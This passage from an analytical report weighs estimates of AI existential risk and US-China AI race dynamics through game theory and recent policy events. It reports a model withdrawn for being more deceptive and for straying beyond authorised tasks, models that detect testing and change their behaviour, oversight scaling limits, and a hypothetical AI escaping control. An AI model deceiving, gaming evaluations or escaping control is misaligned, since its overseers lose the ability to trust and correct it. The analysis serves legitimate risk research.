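LeCun has argued for years that intelligence doesn't come with a wish to dominate. He expects engineers to build guardrails into AI systems and gradually improve them, just as they gradually made jet engines reliable. He also thinks that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so there is nothing yet to make safe. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, adds that LeCun regards stories about doom as harmful in themselves.

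The comparison with jet engines works only if the early failures are survivable. Engineers learned from crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone would get a second attempt with superintelligence. The argument about domination is also weaker than it looks, because a system could seek power as a means to some other goal without wishing to rule. LeCun can still have a much lower p than Tegmark without being certain about either point, if he expects that dangerous behaviour will appear in weak systems first and that people will respond to it.

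Another common reason for doubt is the belief that worried people have misunderstood the technology. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked said that concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But the expert-disagreement survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. That might be because the arguments are convincing, or because worried people spend more time thinking about the risks.

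Tegmark's estimate is close to Yampolskiy's. In 2025 he told the Guardian that he had done a calculation like the one physicists did before the first atomic test, and had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants AI companies to calculate this probability, which he calls the Compton constant, before they build such a system. The constant is a probability of losing control, so it is closer to p than an estimate of extinction would be.

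The figure is connected to *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper that Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels and two other researchers. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games, and used the results to predict how well a chain of supervisors could oversee even stronger systems. A gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess means that the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. At that gap, the researchers estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in three others.

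This is evidence that one proposed method could fail. But Tegmark, unlike the physicists, has to assume that a superintelligence would resemble the stronger player in these games and that nobody will find a better method, so the 90% is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. If that figure is right, then before pausing, a country with the stakes used above would need only 1.2% confidence that its rival would pause too.

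In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the probability that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Smith reproduces the reply, in which Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

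Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, and only by a deadline, so his p is probably higher than 10%. If he puts the chance that someone will build superintelligence within the decade at 70%, and thinks any extinction would come from an unaligned one, his estimate implies a p of more than 14%. It would be higher still if some of the ways of losing control left people alive.

### What tests of current models can show

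Tests of existing models seem like better evidence than opinion. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

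That reason can't apply to superintelligence, which by definition has the capabilities METR found the models lacked. If the review had found the models safe because they were well aligned, that would have been evidence about p, but only weak evidence, since methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. METR also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its favourable verdict is weak evidence even about the models it covers.

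Reuters reported in late September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. So alignment doesn't automatically improve with each new model. But OpenAI noticed the problem and cancelled the release because of it, despite the fierce competition that is supposed to make companies ignore such results.

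A failure rate from tests like these shouldn't be used as a value of p, because a deceptive answer in a test isn't an attempt to take over the world, and a company can usually withdraw a model that misbehaves today. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is aligned, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. A company that keeps retraining a model until it passes could end up with an aligned model or with one that recognises the test.

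The tests can still change a reasonable person's estimate. Someone who expected alignment to be easy, or who expected laboratories to release anything that worked, should be less confident after 2026. How much less confident depends on what they think will happen between these models and superintelligence, which the tests don't measure.

### The laboratories

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. Parekh describes the request as a brake pedal for self-improving models, and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. People can support developing these tools without agreeing to use them, so people with quite different values of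 p could sign.

Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed in September. Smith reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, quickly agreed with it. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law to implement the slowdown. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training runs. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

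All these companies were still building more powerful models. Critics often call this hypocritical, but a player in an assurance game who doesn't trust the others will want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Players in other games can behave the same way, so this behavior alone doesn't show that the companies are in an assurance game.

| Game a company believes it is in | Keeps building while rivals build | Wants a joint halt | Would keep its word if nobody checked |
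|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Yes | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assurance game | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trusted the others |
| Suicide race | No | Yes | Yes |

The laboratories' behaviour is inconsistent with the last row, because a company that literally believed Tegmark's slogan would stop building regardless of what its rivals did. Coxon's resignation fits that row better, though a researcher gives up much less by leaving than a company would by closing.

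Public statements can't show whether a company is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the difference appears only once there is an agreement to break. Amodei's support for inspectors is consistent with either. Someone who planned to comply would want inspectors to check on rivals, and someone who was tempted to cheat might accept inspection in order to restrain everyone else.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which makes his position harder to place in the table. He might think nobody could enforce a pause, especially on China, which is part of his case for keeping a lead. Or he might think superintelligence would be safe enough if careful people built it slowly, in which case his p is below his threshold and he wouldn't want even an enforceable halt. His proposal is therefore closer to RAND's game, in which players choose how fast to go and someone always wins. He seems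 to prefer that everybody keep to a moderate pace, which would make that game an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma about speed.

Hubinger's estimate supports more restraint than his employer's policy does. At the stakes used above, a joint halt is better than racing alone if the risk exceeds 10%. Hubinger and Amodei could still agree about p but disagree about how bad doom is compared with the benefits of success. They might also agree about both and disagree only about whether China would stop.

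In the essays that Parekh compares, leaders and researchers at American laboratories mostly name loss of control as the main danger, but some of the industry doesn't share this concern at all. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, instead names the concentration of power, and wants to give everybody their own superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If the other companies slowed down voluntarily, Meta would have a chance to catch up, so slowing all of them would probably require a law.

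### Washington

President Trump's view of AI risk changed during the autumn, much more than his view of China did. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Around the same time, he wrote that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

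On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Five days later he announced a task force on the subject. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow by the end of January. Reuters reported these dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

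The accord's title is misleading for anyone worried about superintelligence, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The published commitments described above would not stop a company from building a system far more capable than people. They could make American companies more careful, which would lower p if carelessness is the problem but would do little if nobody knows how to align such a system.

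By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned regulation could hold back innovation.

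Trump's move from "hoax" to "guardrails" in two months is a large change for a president, and it is what one would expect if his estimate of the risk had risen from zero to something small. A government with a p of 1% and a threshold of 10% would accept minor precautions and still want to win the race. Trump's condition about China is also consistent with a higher p, because a government in an assurance game would refuse to slow down alone. But such a government would have a strong reason to ask China to slow down with it, and Trump doesn't appear to have done that.

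His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been more explicit about the value of being ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen talks Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was describing L, the harm a rival's success would do, and he placed the danger in the other country's AI rather than in AI that neither country can control.

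Roussel and colleagues were more hopeful in May. They argued that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control would cause. They cited the 2023 order in which President Biden required developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cited polls in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe.

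The polls show what the American public thinks, and the institutions were mostly created under a president who has since left office. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in early 2025 the new administration targeted for dismissal every federal employee still on probation, including most of those working on AI. The paper finds little sign that the administration cared whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The accord and the task force suggest some concern now, but the upward trend that Roussel and colleagues describe as steady has had at least one sharp reversal.

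### Beijing

Chinese officials have acknowledged that people could lose control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that AI systems will one day acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. This is close to this report's definition of doom. But it is one entry in a long list that also includes biased data and leaks of personal information, and a standards committee doesn't decide whether China races to build superintelligence.

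Xi used similar language when he met Trump. According to China's official account of the September talks, he said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that it should remain "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen.

A leader could say they want AI to stay under human control whether they put the chance of losing control at 1% or 90%. They could also mean control by the right humans, since people can misuse or abuse a system that obeys them. Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering, but this does not settle how likely it thinks loss of control is. A government that feared losing control might still say that in public if it suspected a trick to hold China back.

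Chinese companies also say less in public about the danger. Parekh looked for Chinese equivalents of the essays that American laboratory leaders have written about catastrophic risk and found none. Smith identifies two missing pieces in the debate over AI safety, one of which is that China needs to be properly scared. The companies' silence is weak evidence that they are unconcerned, because the head of a Chinese company has much less freedom than Amodei to criticise national policy.

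A government that isn't scared of superintelligence might also have little interest in building it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung doubt that China is racing for it yet, mostly because its public behaviour doesn't look like racing. To explain why Americans believe otherwise, they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies that treat China as a threat. The paper compares this with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers.

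They also doubt that Washington has been racing consistently, because it repeatedly loosened controls on the chips China could buy. That point has weakened since the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, three days before the Shenzhen summit.

Bessent gave a detail that supports their view of China, though he meant it as evidence of American firmness. He said Chinese companies had ordered very few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence. He thought this was because China was trying to build its own chips, in which it was probably many years behind. A country in a desperate hurry to build superintelligence would surely buy the best chips it could get, while one that expected a long contest and worried that Washington might cut off its supply would be more likely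 to do without them.

The strongest evidence against the view that China has no interest in superintelligence is what its companies have announced, such as Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence. A note in the paper also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues could reply that a company's ambitions aren't a national policy, and that "superintelligence" makes a good slogan for selling cloud computing. This is fair, but it applies to American companies as well. Chinese models are also only about half a year behind American ones, so China could be close to superintelligence soon after the United States, even if its government never decides to race.

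Their case is more convincing about the Chinese government's intentions so far than about what it will do next. They suggest that, to show it wants to avoid a race, the United States could share what it learns about alignment, as it once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments have agreed

At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they also agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, and its name doesn't show that either side is worried about superintelligence. It is also unclear which incidents would be serious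 enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that the new working groups mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and he was right in terms of the two-country model. Neither country has to slow its research to comply, so neither gives up any chance of winning. The agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't show whether either government would accept a disadvantage to avoid doom. Restraint on chips and export controls would involve such a disadvantage, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,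 tech disputes linger* that the disputes over them were still unresolved when the talks ended.

Both governments have said publicly that AI can be dangerous and that people should control it. Neither has said that building superintelligence would probably end in disaster for the country that built it, or even that the risk is too high to accept. An agreement to pause would require both to believe at least that the risk is too high. Their private estimates of the risk could be much higher than their public statements suggest, but that wouldn't be enough for an agreement unless each side learned of the other's estimate.

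A president who calls the danger a hoax presumably puts p close to zero and would keep racing if China stopped. Chinese leaders who took Trump's September remark literally would have little reason to pause, even if they were privately frightened. American officials who privately shared Hubinger's fears would have the same difficulty with a government that calls them fear-mongering.

The incident channel could help with this, though neither government created it for that purpose. If an American system escaped its developers' control and Washington told Beijing, both governments would have the same evidence about p, and each would know that the other had it. They would first have to agree that escapes are among the incidents they report. Washington would also have to be willing to admit the escape to a rival, which might learn as much about an American laboratory's weaknesses as about the technology's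 danger.
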